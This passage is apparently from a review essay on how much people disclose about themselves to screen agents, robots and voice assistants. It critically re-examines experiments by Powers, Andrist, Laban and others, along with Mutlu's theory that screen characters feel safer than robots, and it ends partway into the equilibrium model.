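# Telling personal things to virtual agents and to physical robots: the evidence, the explanations, and the consequences for privacy and wellbeing

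## What self-disclosure is and how researchers measure it

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal facts, feelings or opinions about oneself. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly between friends, between partners, and between patients and therapists. People also disclose to machines, and since the 2000s researchers have asked whether they reveal more to an animated character on a screen, a robot in the same room, or a program with no body. In some experiments people disclosed more to the character on the screen, in others there was no difference, and in others people opened up to a robot over several weeks.

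*Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical experiment. Volunteers came to a laboratory for an interview about their health habits. After asking about exercise, weight and flossing, the interviewer asked a more awkward question: had they ever said something on purpose to hurt another person? Some volunteers were interviewed by a face on a computer monitor, and others by a robot about 1.35 metres tall, standing a little over a metre away. The researchers had modelled the on-screen face on the robot. All the volunteers typed their answers, and they wrote more about their own bad behaviour to the on-screen face than to the robot.

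A robot in the room may discourage disclosure because it feels like a witness, causing evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged by someone who is present or watching. Another proposal draws on proxemics, the study of how people use distance towards others, and holds that a screen feels safer. One could also have predicted more disclosure to the robot, since it is a kind of company and people talk to company.

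### Breadth, depth and intimacy

Definitions of self-disclosure vary. Kreiner and Levi-Belz (2019), in *Self-Disclosure Here and Now*, review several and find agreement that disclosure is verbal and takes place between people. Research on disclosure to machines has to drop the requirement that the listener be human. Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, add that disclosure is voluntary, which excludes anything a sensor or purchase history reveals.

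Whether a remark counts as self-disclosure also depends on what the listener already knows. Kreiner and Levi-Belz borrow the example of a speaker who mentions being a relief teacher. The remark reveals the speaker's job to a stranger, but it reveals nothing personal to someone who already knows the job and is trying to agree on a date.

Researchers usually describe disclosure along three dimensions. Breadth is the number of topics a person covers, depth is how intimate the content is, and duration is the time the person spends on it. A five-minute disclosure could be broad, touching on work, money, family and health, or deep, staying on the end of a marriage. Depth includes both descriptive intimacy, which means disclosing personal facts such as the size of a debt, and evaluative intimacy, which means disclosing feelings, opinions and judgements, such as the shame of having a brother pay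 for dinner. A person can therefore tell a machine many facts while revealing very little about how they feel about them.

### Why people tell, and why they hold back

People disclose partly to get sympathy, advice, practical help or a closer relationship. Some of the benefit seems not to require a reply. Laban's doctoral thesis, *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being* (2023), cites evidence that putting a feeling into words can dampen it. It also describes the psychologist James Pennebaker's exercises, in which people write about their own experiences. Studies have linked these exercises to better mood, lower blood pressure and fewer depressive symptoms. If disclosure can help without a reply, people could benefit from confiding in a listener that understands very little.

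The reasons for holding back are mostly social. Laban lists shame, stigma, loss of control and fear of being judged badly, which lead patients to keep things from doctors and therapists, and employees to keep things from colleagues. People also hold back to avoid distressing the listener. Those who are ill often prefer to talk to other patients or to a professional, because relatives might worry and make them worry in turn. Laban suggests that robots and other artificial agents could avoid some of these barriers, because people regard such agents as objects.

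Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes how disclosure changes as a relationship grows. Acquaintances begin with safe topics and reveal little about them. If both find the exchange worth the risks, they gradually disclose more intimate things, and they pull back when the drawbacks increase. This process depends largely on reciprocity, which Ferland and colleagues define as answering a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. Too little in return leaves the speaker exposed, and too much feels invasive. Disclosure is also linked to liking. Kreiner and Levi-Belz cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which people disclosed more to those they already liked, and liked others more after disclosing to them.

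People can disclose to a machine that does not reciprocate, although on a strict reading of the theory they should tell it little, because it has no personal life to reveal in exchange. Ferland and colleagues had people plan their days with a spoken assistant that had almost no social ability and did not reciprocate. Users disclosed fairly often and kept doing so over several sessions, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear from this study whether deep disclosure can also occur without reciprocity, because planning a day invites remarks about habits and preferences more than secrets.

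### Five kinds of system

Embodiment refers to whether a system has no body, a virtual body or a physical one. Studies often group together systems that differ in embodiment and in how people encounter them.

| System | Body | How the person meets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | None | Typing | ChatGPT |
| Voice assistant | None beyond a loudspeaker | Speaking aloud | Alexa |
| Virtual agent | Animated face or figure | On a screen or in a headset | The on-screen face in the health interview |
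| Robot over video | Physical, but somewhere else | On a screen | The humanoid robot Pepper, on a video call |
| Co-located robot | Physical | In the same room | The robot in the health interview |

The categories overlap a little, since ChatGPT can also talk, but the differences between them affect what a result means. In Laban's studies over several weeks, participants met the robot Pepper through Zoom, so the findings cannot show the effect of sharing a room with it. A voice assistant and a robot differ in face, size and movement, and any of these could explain a difference in results between them. Many of the experiments also use a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous. This keeps the conversation smooth, but the machine may respond to people better in the experiment than the version on sale does.

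The systems in wide use today have no bodies. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that relays a Bloomberg report. Amazon now gives all Prime members Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its voice assistant, at no extra charge, as Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. At the Japanese launch, an Amazon manager said that customers in Japan had had nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in three years, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). The manager listed alarms, weather, music and family calls as the uses, so the figure is much better evidence that people use Alexa habitually than that they confide in it.

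Social robots, which have a physical body and are built to interact socially with people, have been less successful in the home. Laban describes the case of Jibo, a family robot that its makers introduced in 2014. The company announced layoffs in 2017, sold its assets in 2018 and told owners in 2019 that it would shut down the servers. The Japanese firm NTT acquired the assets in 2020 and marketed the robot to health care and education businesses instead. Most of the virtual agents in the disclosure experiments are research prototypes. Applying those experiments to people who confide in a chatbot therefore means generalizing from systems with a face or a body to one that has neither.

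### Five measures and how they disagree

Suppose two people answer the question about hurting someone on purpose. The first types, "Yes. I told my sister I was ashamed of her." The second types, "Not really. I try to be kind to people, although everyone gets a bit short at work sometimes, and I think the important thing is to notice it and move on without making a fuss." The second answer is longer, but the first is more personal.

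The second discloses more by word count, with 35 words to 10. Researchers have counted words since at least 1968. The method requires no human judgement and can track changes from moment to moment, and Laban notes that earlier studies link higher counts to greater disclosure. But a confession and padding of the same length get the same count. Counts also depend on how talkative people are and whether they type or speak.

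Some researchers measure self-disclosure by whether people admit to bad behaviour. Powers and colleagues took their sensitive questions from the Crowne–Marlowe scales, which psychologists use to detect socially desirable responding, or answering to look good instead of truthfully. The items describe failings so common that a denial is suspicious. But nobody checks the answers, so a denial doesn't prove that any one person is lying, and yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure for comparing small groups. In the health interview, word counts differed significantly between screen and robot, while admissions showed only a nonsignificant trend.

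The first answer also scores higher on coded intimacy, for which independent judges read what people said and rate how intimate the facts are (descriptive) and how much feeling or judgement the speaker expresses (evaluative). Of the measures based on what people say, this one comes closest to what most people mean by opening up. But coding is slow, and judges' own histories influence their ratings. Kreiner and Levi-Belz cite a study of online forum messages in which agreement between trained judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, which is decent but imperfect.

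Self-report might rank these two people in either order, since the second may feel rather candid and the first may think that ten words revealed little. Some questionnaires treat disclosure as a lasting trait. The best known is the Jourard Self-Disclosure Questionnaire, and *Is the Excessive Use of Microblogs an Internet Addiction?* describes a 60-item version. Respondents score 0 for having told another person nothing about a topic, 1 for having spoken in general terms and 2 for full detail. Lying is marked separately but also counts as 0, so the total doesn't distinguish people who lied from people who said nothing. Other questionnaires ask about the conversation that has just ended. In *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers*, participants rated statements such as "I expressed my true and deep core feelings"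 from 1 to 7. Such items measure the speaker's own sense of having taken a risk, which a transcript cannot show. But the wish to look good, which the research is trying to detect, can also bias the answers.

Stated willingness is the weakest of the five as evidence about behaviour, because it records only what people expect to do. Researchers describe a situation or a listener and ask people what they would be willing to say. Both of our imaginary volunteers might tick "very willing" beforehand, but only one of them would mean it. The method is cheap, and it lets researchers ask about topics that ethics boards would not let them raise in a laboratory.

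Using several measures together helps, but it can still leave unclear whether people disclosed more about themselves. In *Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 96 students talked about mental wellbeing with an AI chatbot that had an animated body. The researchers measured word count and depth, which they coded separately for information, thoughts and feelings. Half of the students spoke as themselves, and the other half spoke as a real person they knew. The second group scored higher on word count and overall depth, but the troubles they described belonged to someone else. A claim that people "disclosed more" to one machine than to another is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and whom the words were about.

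### ELIZA and the computer form

The idea that people might confide in a machine is older than these systems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and, without understanding it, turned it back into a question, like a therapist who mostly reflects what the client says. Weizenbaum later recalled, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The anecdote concerns only one person, but it is telling that she wanted privacy from Weizenbaum while she talked to the program.

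Firmer evidence comes from studies of forms. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 and found that people disclosed more on a computer, by an average of 0.33 of a standard deviation, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was large compared with face-to-face interviews (0.62) and small compared with paper forms (0.20), which suggests that most of the effect came from the absence of an interviewer. It was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and it shrank over time, from an average of 0.63 in studies up to 1982 to a significantly lower level in those from 1992 to 1994. A larger meta-analysis by Richman, Kiesler, Weisband and Drasgow (1999) found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires, though people still distorted their answers less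 on a computer than in front of an interviewer. But when people talk to each other, a computer does not seem to increase disclosure. *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of such conversations, found more disclosure face to face than through a computer, and the size of the gap depended on how the researchers had measured disclosure.

This research on forms doesn't show what happens when the computer has a face. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's actual presence did. A still picture is very different from a character that speaks and moves its eyes, and even more different from a robot. Powers and colleagues nevertheless applied the same reasoning to robots. They argued that if another person's presence makes people guarded, people should disclose less to a robot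 than to an animated face, and less to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen.

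## One-session experiments that compare a screen agent with a robot

The idea that people tell a character on a screen more than they tell a robot depends heavily on a health interview study by Powers and colleagues. They recruited 113 people in and around Carnegie Mellon University, with an average age of 26, and randomly assigned each to one of four listeners. Nineteen people talked to an animated face on a computer monitor, and another 19 talked to the same face on a large projection screen. Thirty-eight talked to a real robot called Pearl, shown on the large screen by live video from another room. The remaining 37 talked to Pearl in person. The video condition allowed the researchers to separate the effect of talking to a robot from the effect of sharing a room with one.

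The machine spoke in a male voice in every condition. It asked participants about hurtful remarks, and also whether they were good listeners, whether they treated obnoxious people well and whether they had ever neglected to help someone in need. The conversation took 10 to 15 minutes, and a 120-question survey followed.

### The health interview

| | Agent on monitor | Projected agent | Robot over video | Co-located robot |
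|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Words about own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Minutes in conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Sense of presence (rating) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Trustworthiness (rating) | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
| Lifelikeness (rating) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

People wrote roughly 26 words about their own bad behaviour to the animated face and 16 to the robot. Powers and colleagues compared the two agent groups with the two robot groups and found a statistically significant difference (p < .05), meaning that chance alone would produce one this large less than one time in twenty. In their abstract, they rank the agent first for disclosure, the robot over video second and the co-located robot last. The averages follow that order, but the robot over video (16.3 words) and the co-located robot (15.7) were almost equal,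 and neither that difference nor the six-word difference between the two agent groups was significant.

People therefore wrote as little to a robot on a screen as to a robot in the room, even though they felt a much stronger sense of presence with the one in the room. They wrote more to an animated face than to a real robot, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show that screens themselves make people open up.

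The closest comparison in the design is between the projected agent and the robot over video, because both appeared on a large screen 1.27 metres away. Their averages differed by 6.3 words, and the paper reports no separate test of that difference. The highest average came from the monitor, which was also the most ordinary set-up, with a small face about half a metre away on the kind of screen people type at every day. The faces also differed in size, as the projected agent's head was 33 centimetres wide and Pearl's was 20.

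People denied more in the robot conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Women confessed more than men. Perhaps about as many people confessed to the robot but wrote less about it. Or perhaps the robot did lead more people to deny things, but the study had too few questions and participants to detect the effect.

The word counts come from fewer people than the group sizes suggest. A test's degrees of freedom depend on how many people it includes, and those of the word-count test (3 and 81) imply about 87 people, after allowing for the two control variables, gender and speech comprehension. About 26 of the 113 participants are therefore missing from that test, whereas the tests of conversation time and recall include nearly everyone. Powers and colleagues attribute missing scores in general to machine faults, lost logs and unanswered survey items, but they don't report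 which groups lost people. If the losses were even across groups, about 15 people remained in each agent group. One person typing an extra 100 words would then raise a group's average by almost seven words, more than the gap between the projected agent and the robot over video.

On the same assumption, the difference between agents and robots is about half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, somewhat larger than the average Weisband and Kiesler found for computer forms, but with so few participants the true difference could be much smaller. The test across all four groups was borderline. Its F value was 2.6, just below the usual cut-off of about 2.7, although the paper reports p = .05.

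Powers and colleagues also list seven behavioural outcomes, counting recognition and recall separately, and thirteen survey scales. If none of these twenty outcomes truly differed, about one would still be expected to come out significant at the .05 level. The researchers guarded against this for the personality ratings by testing them together, but they applied no correction across the behavioural measures. The word-count result is plausible, though its margin is thin, and the researchers had predicted it, with reasons, before they ran the experiment.

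### Guarded, or just distracted?

Powers and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of greater evaluation apprehension, but they did not measure it. Their survey asked about mood and mental effort, and neither differed between the groups. The groups did differ in how much they liked the listener. Participants rated the robots as more trustworthy, competent and helpful than the agents, and spent about a minute longer with them. If trust and liking were enough to make people talk about their failings, participants should have disclosed the most to the co-located robot.

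The memory results suggest that distraction could be another explanation. Pearl told participants about several ways to keep the mind active, such as crosswords, chess and reading. People who had talked to an agent later recalled 2.5 of these on average, those who had seen the robot over video recalled 2, and those who had sat with it recalled 1.4. The researchers suggest that the co-located robot may have distracted people, who were clearly more entertained by it. People distracted by a robot may also type shorter answers, even if they have no wish to hide anything.

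Word counts for the answers about exercise and flossing could tell these explanations apart. If people wrote less to the robot on those topics too, the robot was making them terse in general. If they wrote less only about hurting people, they were being careful. The paper reports word counts only for the sensitive questions.

Comprehension problems also complicate the comparison. A few participants, especially in the co-located group, were not fluent in English and struggled with the robot's synthetic speech. People who reported trouble understanding were more likely to leave answers incomplete or to type that they didn't understand. Powers and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, using one survey item about how well people had understood. The adjustment helps, but a single self-rating corrects only roughly for a problem that directly shortens answers and was worst in one of the groups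 that wrote least.

The researchers tested only one pair of robot and agent, and wrote that another pair might have given different results. They would not claim that the finding generalized until others had repeated it with other machines. Later summaries tend to omit these limits. For example, a table of earlier work in *Better Data from AI Users*, a study of children talking to robots at home, gives only the conclusion that the agent is more effective.

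### One experiment in two papers

In 2008 the same four researchers, now with Kiesler as first author, published *Anthropomorphic Interactions with a Robot and Robot-like Agent*. The paper may report the 2007 experiment again, though it can look like a replication. Wright (2021), who summarises it under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes a robot in the room, the same robot on a big screen, an agent on a nearby computer and an agent on a big screen. Wright also quotes the instruction to participants that they would "have a discussion with this robot about basic health habits", and the same sentence appears in the 2007 paper.

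The two papers very probably report the same experiment, since the team, conditions, instruction and main findings match, so they should be counted as one study. In both, people disclosed less to the physical robot, and distance made little difference.

According to Wright's summary, participants did not regard the agent as a "real" robot, and some were disappointed to meet one on a screen after expecting a robot. They treated the exchange more like an administrative process that needed their details, and were more comfortable supplying them. The agent's advantage may therefore have come partly from what people thought they were doing, since a person filling in a form may give a fuller answer than a person making conversation, without feeling any safer. The instruction may also have affected how participants saw the agent, because it told everyone to expect a discussion with a robot, and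 in half of the conditions they did not have one.

### Two experiments on looking away

A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied how eye contact affects disclosure. Gaze aversion, or looking away from the other person, can show that a speaker is thinking or wants to keep speaking. It can also make a conversation feel less intense, because a listener who never looks away seems to stare.

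For *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents* (2013), Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher filmed 24 pairs of strangers talking about films and timed when each person looked away. Listeners glanced away for 1.1 seconds on average, with about 7 seconds between glances. The researchers then programmed animated characters with these timings and tested the characters on 24 people.

In the disclosure task, Lily, a life-size character on a projection screen, was presented as training to be a therapist's aide. She asked five questions, starting with what people liked to do in their free time and ending with what they hoped to accomplish before they died. Lily looked away at humanlike moments for eight participants and never looked away for another eight. For the last eight, the program reversed the timings, so she looked away when a person would have made eye contact. People gave longer answers when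 Lily's timing was humanlike than when she never looked away (p = .042) or when the timings were reversed (p = .037).

These p-values are probably too small. The tests have 110 degrees of freedom, which is possible with 24 people only if the analysis counted each of the roughly 120 answers separately. But talkative people give long answers to every question, so five answers from one person carry much less information than one answer from each of five people. With eight people per version, two or three talkative participants in the same group could produce the result.

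The reversed version may also be a poor test of the fine timing of gaze. Human listeners looked away for about one second in every eight, so if the program swapped looking and not looking exactly, the reversed Lily looked away most of the time while people talked to her. People might well give shorter answers to a listener like that, whatever the fine timing of her gaze.

A year later, *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots* (Andrist, Tan and colleagues, 2014) adapted the model to NAO, a small humanoid robot that has to turn its head to look away because it cannot move its eyes. In a study with 30 people, well-timed aversions made the robot seem more thoughtful and helped it keep its turn to speak. The abstract mentions no gain in disclosure, and two later papers confirm that there was none. *The virtual and the physical* (Mutlu, 2020) lists the disclosure hypothesis as supported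 for the agent but not for the robot. *Influence of Robot-Gaze Aversion on Human-Behavioral Dynamics and Perceptual Cognition* (Somashekarappa and Howes, 2024) reports that the robot's glances while listening affected neither comfort nor disclosure.

Together, the two experiments compare the effect of a gaze cue in an agent and in a robot, but they didn't test whether people disclosed more to the agent than to the robot. Each used its own participants and compared versions of only one body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people said 15 words to the staring agent, 25 to the agent with well-timed gaze, and 40 to the robot whichever way it looked. The gaze cue would then have increased disclosure to the agent but not to the robot, as the researchers found, yet the robot would still have received far more disclosure.

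Even that comparison is weak. A significant result in one study and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the effects differ, because the results may fall just on either side of the threshold. Testing for a difference would require a single experiment that randomly assigns people to the agent or the robot as well as to a gaze pattern. Physical presence was also not the only difference between the two. Lily, the agent, smiled, blinked and moved her eyes, while NAO, the robot, turned its whole head to look away, which may look less like tact and more like a loss of interest.

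Mutlu, who worked on both studies, acknowledges that errors in implementation, sampling or measurement could explain the contrast, but he still uses it to argue that people approach screens and robots in different frames of mind. He also describes both studies as within-participants designs, in which each person meets every version, but according to the 2013 paper each person met only one. This makes the agent result weaker than his account suggests, because differences between people add noise that a within-participants design removes.

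His summary table seems to contradict the 2013 paper on another point. Andrist and colleagues write in their abstract that the gaze-averting agents "are perceived as thinking", but Mutlu lists thoughtfulness as unsupported for the agent. The full paper reports two tasks that explain the difference. In one, a character at a library help desk paused for 4 to 10 seconds before answering, and people waited longer before repeating their question if it had looked away at the right time. The researchers took the waiting as a sign that people thought it was thinking. In the other, people rated a character's job-interview answers for thoughtfulness and related qualities, and gaze made no significant difference to the ratings (p = .98 and .97).

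### A person, a robot and a loudspeaker

The experiments described so far had no human listener. Laban, George and colleagues (2020) compared a person, a NAO robot and a Google Nest Mini, a small voice-assistant loudspeaker, in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*. They ran three experiments at the University of Glasgow, with 26, 27 and 61 people, most of whom had never interacted with a robot. Each participant talked to all three listeners in random order, so the researchers could compare how the same person spoke to each one. This reduces the effect that differences in talkativeness between people can have on the results of small studies.

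One experimenter acted as the human listener and secretly operated both machines by pressing buttons. All three listeners used the same scripted questions, and the experimenter stayed silent while participants answered. Participants believed that the machines were autonomous and that nobody was actively listening when they spoke to them. The first experiment asked about academic assessment, money and the balance between university and life. The later experiments added family, romantic relationships and physical and mental health. Participants answered aloud in a soundproof room, and the researchers counted their words. The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they had disclosed.

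| | Experiment 1 (26 people) | Experiment 2 (27 people) | Experiment 3 (61 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words to the person | 131.7 | 88.7 | 127.2 |
| Words to the robot | 96.5 | 46.2 | 85.8 |
| Words to the voice assistant | 90.2 | 47.0 | 84.5 |
| Felt disclosure to the person | 3.76 | 4.12 | 3.63 |
| Felt disclosure to the robot | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Felt disclosure to the voice assistant | 2.84 | 2.97 | 2.98 |

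Participants gave their longest answers to the person in every experiment. In the second and third, they said about 40 more words to the person than to either machine, which was a significant difference. In the first, the difference was similar but too variable to be significant.

Results for the robot and the loudspeaker were almost the same. Because a nonsignificant difference can simply mean that a study was too small, the confidence interval is more informative. In the third experiment, the 95% interval runs from 24 fewer words for the loudspeaker to 22 more, or about a quarter in either direction. In Powers and colleagues' health interview, people wrote about 60% more to the agents than to the robots. The same proportion here would be about 50 words, well outside the interval, so a difference that large is very unlikely for these questions and this pair of machines.

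This isn't a failed replication, because a loudspeaker is not a virtual agent and lacks the face that was always present in the health interview. The questions were also much milder. Students have little reason to hide their answers about money or hobbies, and in the research on computer forms, having no interviewer mattered more for sensitive questions. The experiments by Laban and colleagues would probably have missed an effect that appears only when people have something to be ashamed of.

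Laban and colleagues started from media richness theory, which holds that people communicate complex messages better through channels that carry more cues, such as gestures and body language. If this extended to robots, people should have disclosed more to NAO than to a loudspeaker. NAO looked at participants, simulated breathing and moved expressively as it talked, and for the third experiment the researchers also made it nod. None of this produced longer answers. The robot's body may have encouraged people to talk while its presence made them cautious, so that the two effects cancelled out, but the results can be explained without assuming this.

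People told the experimenter the most, even though he was the only one of the three listeners who could think badly of them. This counts against any simple version of evaluation apprehension, the idea that people hold back because they fear being judged. For mild questions, conversational manners may outweigh that fear, because it feels much ruder to give a one-line answer to a silent, nodding person than to a loudspeaker.

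People's sense of how much they had disclosed did not always match the word counts. In the second experiment they said 46 words to the robot and 47 to the loudspeaker, yet felt they had told the robot significantly more (3.87 against 2.97). The difference was smaller and not significant in the other two experiments. Perhaps they told the robot more personal things in about the same number of words, or perhaps talking to something with a face feels more like confiding. Nobody coded the answers for intimacy, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

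The robot's body clearly affected how people spoke. In the third experiment, their voices averaged 268 hertz with NAO, compared with about 212 with the person and 211 with the loudspeaker, a difference that is easy to hear. NAO looks like a child, and people may have been talking to it the way they talk to children. Laban and colleagues conclude that embodiment influences disclosure, but part of their evidence is this kind of change in voice, and most of the rest is the difference between talking to a human and talking to a machine. Their figures for how much people disclosed give no reason to think that a robot's body affects the amount.

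### The topics stayed the same, but who chose them?

In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts of these three experiments to check whether any theme came up more often with one listener than with another. To identify the themes, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, had an algorithm group answers with similar meanings, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, label the groups. Each experiment yielded three themes, such as "Family Relationships and Dynamics".

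No theme differed significantly between the robot, the person and the loudspeaker. Complaints about feedback from lecturers came closest, with three made to the robot, ten to the person and eleven to the loudspeaker (p = .093). With nine themes tested, one result like that could easily occur by chance.

An even spread of themes across the listeners is close to what the design guarantees, because the experimenters chose the topics (money, family or health) and assigned them to the listeners at random. An answer to a question about money will usually be classed under money, whoever asked. Chiang and colleagues partly recognise this when they note that the questions may have constrained what people said. The themes are also broad. "I don't really budget" and "I owe four thousand pounds and my parents don't know" both belong under finances, though the second reveals much more.

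Their second analysis measured how similarly people worded their answers to different listeners. Two of the three language-processing methods gave high similarity scores, between 0.79 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The third, which represents whole sentences, gave scores between 0.27 and 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5 the researchers had set. They attribute the lower scores to how this method handles sentence structure. All these scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The similarity between two answers on the same theme to the same listener would have been a more useful yardstick than the threshold. If two people talking to the robot about money also score 0.85, then a score of 0.85 between robot and loudspeaker means that the listener made no difference to the wording.

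The reanalysis rules out a crude effect in which people answer one machine's questions but evade the other's. It cannot show whether people made more intimate disclosures to one of them. Chiang and colleagues also note that a single session may be too short for such disclosures to emerge.

### What reviews of robot bodies can add

Reviews of physical and virtual bodies mostly favour the robot. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) pooled experiments on the effects of a physical body and counted 63.1% of the results as improvements and 6.1% as negative. *The Effects of Physically Embodied Multiple Conversation Robots on the Elderly* cites a survey by Li, which found that people viewed robots in the room more positively than robots on a screen and found them more persuasive.

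Most of those results concern how people perceive a machine and how well they perform a task with it. Participants in the health interview likewise preferred the co-located robot on almost every rating, but it did worse on some outcomes, including disclosure. Similarly, in an older experiment by Yamato and colleagues, which Powers and colleagues cite, people felt closer to a robot rabbit, but a rabbit on a screen had more influence on which colour names they chose. A count of how often physical bodies do better is therefore weak evidence about disclosure, and it gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

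*Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) compared chatbots with different faces on a screen and found that a non-human appearance had little effect on what people disclosed. But no one met a physical robot, and showing people a picture of a robot can't replace comparing a screen agent with a physical one either.

All the machines in the experiments above also followed scripts or simple dialogue rules. Lily could ask what someone hoped to do before they died, but she could not follow up on the answer. A machine that runs on a language model can, and a good follow-up question might easily add more words than the ten-word difference between Pearl and her animated double. Researchers have begun to build such machines. *Talking surveys*, a paper on AI interviewers with photorealistic faces, cites Laban's work for the view that having a body, whether physical or virtual, can help people overcome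 shame or stigma. That view does not imply that either kind of body works better than the other.

| Study | Design | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers and colleagues (2007; probably the same experiment as the 2008 paper) | 113 people, one listener each; about 87 in the word-count test | Animated face on a monitor or projected; robot over video or in the room | Typed words about own bad behaviour; admissions | More words to the agents than to the robots; no significant difference in admissions, or between the two robots |
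| Andrist and colleagues (2013) | 24 people, eight per gaze pattern | Virtual agent with well-timed, reversed or no gaze aversion | Spoken words | Longer answers with well-timed aversion |
| Andrist and colleagues (2014) | 30 people | NAO robot with different gaze patterns | Disclosure | No effect of gaze aversion |
| Laban and colleagues (2020) | Three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 people; everyone met all listeners | Person, NAO robot and voice assistant without a face | Spoken words; felt disclosure | Most words to the person, significantly so in the second and third experiments; no difference in length between robot and assistant |
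| Chiang and colleagues (2025) | Reanalysis of the same three experiments | Person, NAO robot and voice assistant | Themes and similarity of meaning | No significant difference in themes, though the researchers' questions largely set them |

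## The theory that a screen feels safer than a robot

In 2020 Mutlu proposed that a character on a screen feels safer than a robot because people bring different expectations to each. He calls these expectations "frames of mind", mental templates that people use to interpret what they meet and decide how to act. With a virtual agent, the frame is "I am in a theater play", in which someone else has written the script and the person watches or takes a small part. With a robot, the frame is "What am I encountering?" He compares the person to a hunter-gatherer who comes across a wild animal and wonders whether it is dangerous, whether to run away and whether it could be useful.

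He offers both scenes as metaphors for building a theory, not as accurate descriptions of real encounters. He devised the theory to explain the two gaze experiments, in which well-timed glances away led people to say more to the animated character Lily but not to the robot NAO. Because the theory came after those results, they cannot also serve as a test of it.

### Five differences between a character and a robot

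Mutlu breaks the difference down into five mechanisms. One is situativity, the idea that what people think and learn depends on their surroundings. A robot enters the user's surroundings, while a screen character draws the user into its own. His example is Minnie, a tabletop robot that schoolchildren read to. The designers expected children to sit at a table with the book between them and the robot, but children who preferred the sofa put Minnie there and propped it up with a pillow. Users can rearrange a screen character's world in this way only if a programmer has provided for it.

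Screen characters and robots differ in interactivity, or how an encounter unfolds. An encounter with a screen character follows a plot, as in interactive theatre, where the audience joins in at points the author has chosen. An encounter with a robot develops from what the person and the robot do together.

Agency concerns who is in control. People open and close a program when they want, but a robot can come to them. Mutlu draws on earlier fieldwork in a hospital where a robot called Tug delivered items such as blood samples. Tug drove itself along the corridors and kept announcing its arrival until someone collected the delivery. One worker complained that it "just barrels right on", and another described threatening to kick it in the camera.

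Proxemics is about distance. A robot can enter someone's personal space or come up from behind, and the person can step back. A screen character stays face to face with the user at about reading distance. Mutlu calls this fixed separation a "mystic gulf", the composer Richard Wagner's phrase for the gap that an orchestra pit creates between actors and audience.

Believability concerns how people can respond emotionally to things they know are unreal. Someone playing a video game can safely believe for a moment that a griffin is attacking, and feel afraid, because they know it is a game. The robot Tug left less room for make-believe. A worker it had clipped in a corridor remarked, "It does hurt." A machine that can run into people is real and matters to them, whatever they would like to imagine.

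### From safety to disclosure

The prediction about disclosure comes mainly from agency and believability. A robot seems to have goals of its own, so people may want to trust it before they tell it anything personal, and a first meeting leaves little time to build that trust. A screen character seems to belong to a fiction that can't harm them, so they can let themselves feel emotion, and Mutlu suggests that disclosure "might naturally follow". Proxemics could add to this, since the character can't move closer as the conversation turns personal. Situativity and interactivity seem less relevant to an interview, where both kinds of machine ask scripted questions and neither uses the objects in the room.

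The argument is least convincing when it moves from feeling emotion to disclosing. Theatre audiences cry over characters without telling the actors anything personal. Mutlu argues that fiction feels safe because it doesn't concern the viewer, but a question about whether you have ever hurt someone on purpose concerns you whoever asks it. One of the studies he cites found that people reacted about as strongly to fictional material as to real material when the material was relevant to their own lives. If that is right, thinking of the interviewer as a fictional character may not make people feel much safer once the questions become personal.

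The theory also fits the gaze results less well than it first seems to. It predicts that people will tell a robot less overall, which the gaze experiments did not test. To explain why considerate gaze helped only with the agent, Mutlu must also assume that people have to trust a robot before its considerate gaze can help. That may be true, but one could just as easily argue that wary people benefit most from a listener who doesn't stare.

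Mutlu calls his explanations tentative and names several alternatives. NAO looked more like a product than Lily did and had no moving mouth, so people may have missed signs of empathy in the robot. The encounters were also brief, and he thinks people might open up to a robot after several meetings. He is similarly cautious in recommending virtual characters for counselling, teaching and coaching, and robots for physical help in daily life.

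### The equilibrium model

An older theory makes a more exact connection between distance and disclosure. Argyle and Dean (1965), in *Eye-Contact, Distance and Affiliation*, proposed that two people in conversation settle on a comfortable level of intimacy and try to keep it there. Mutlu gives the model as a formula:

Intimacy = f(eye contact, physical proximity, intimacy of topic, amount of smiling, …)

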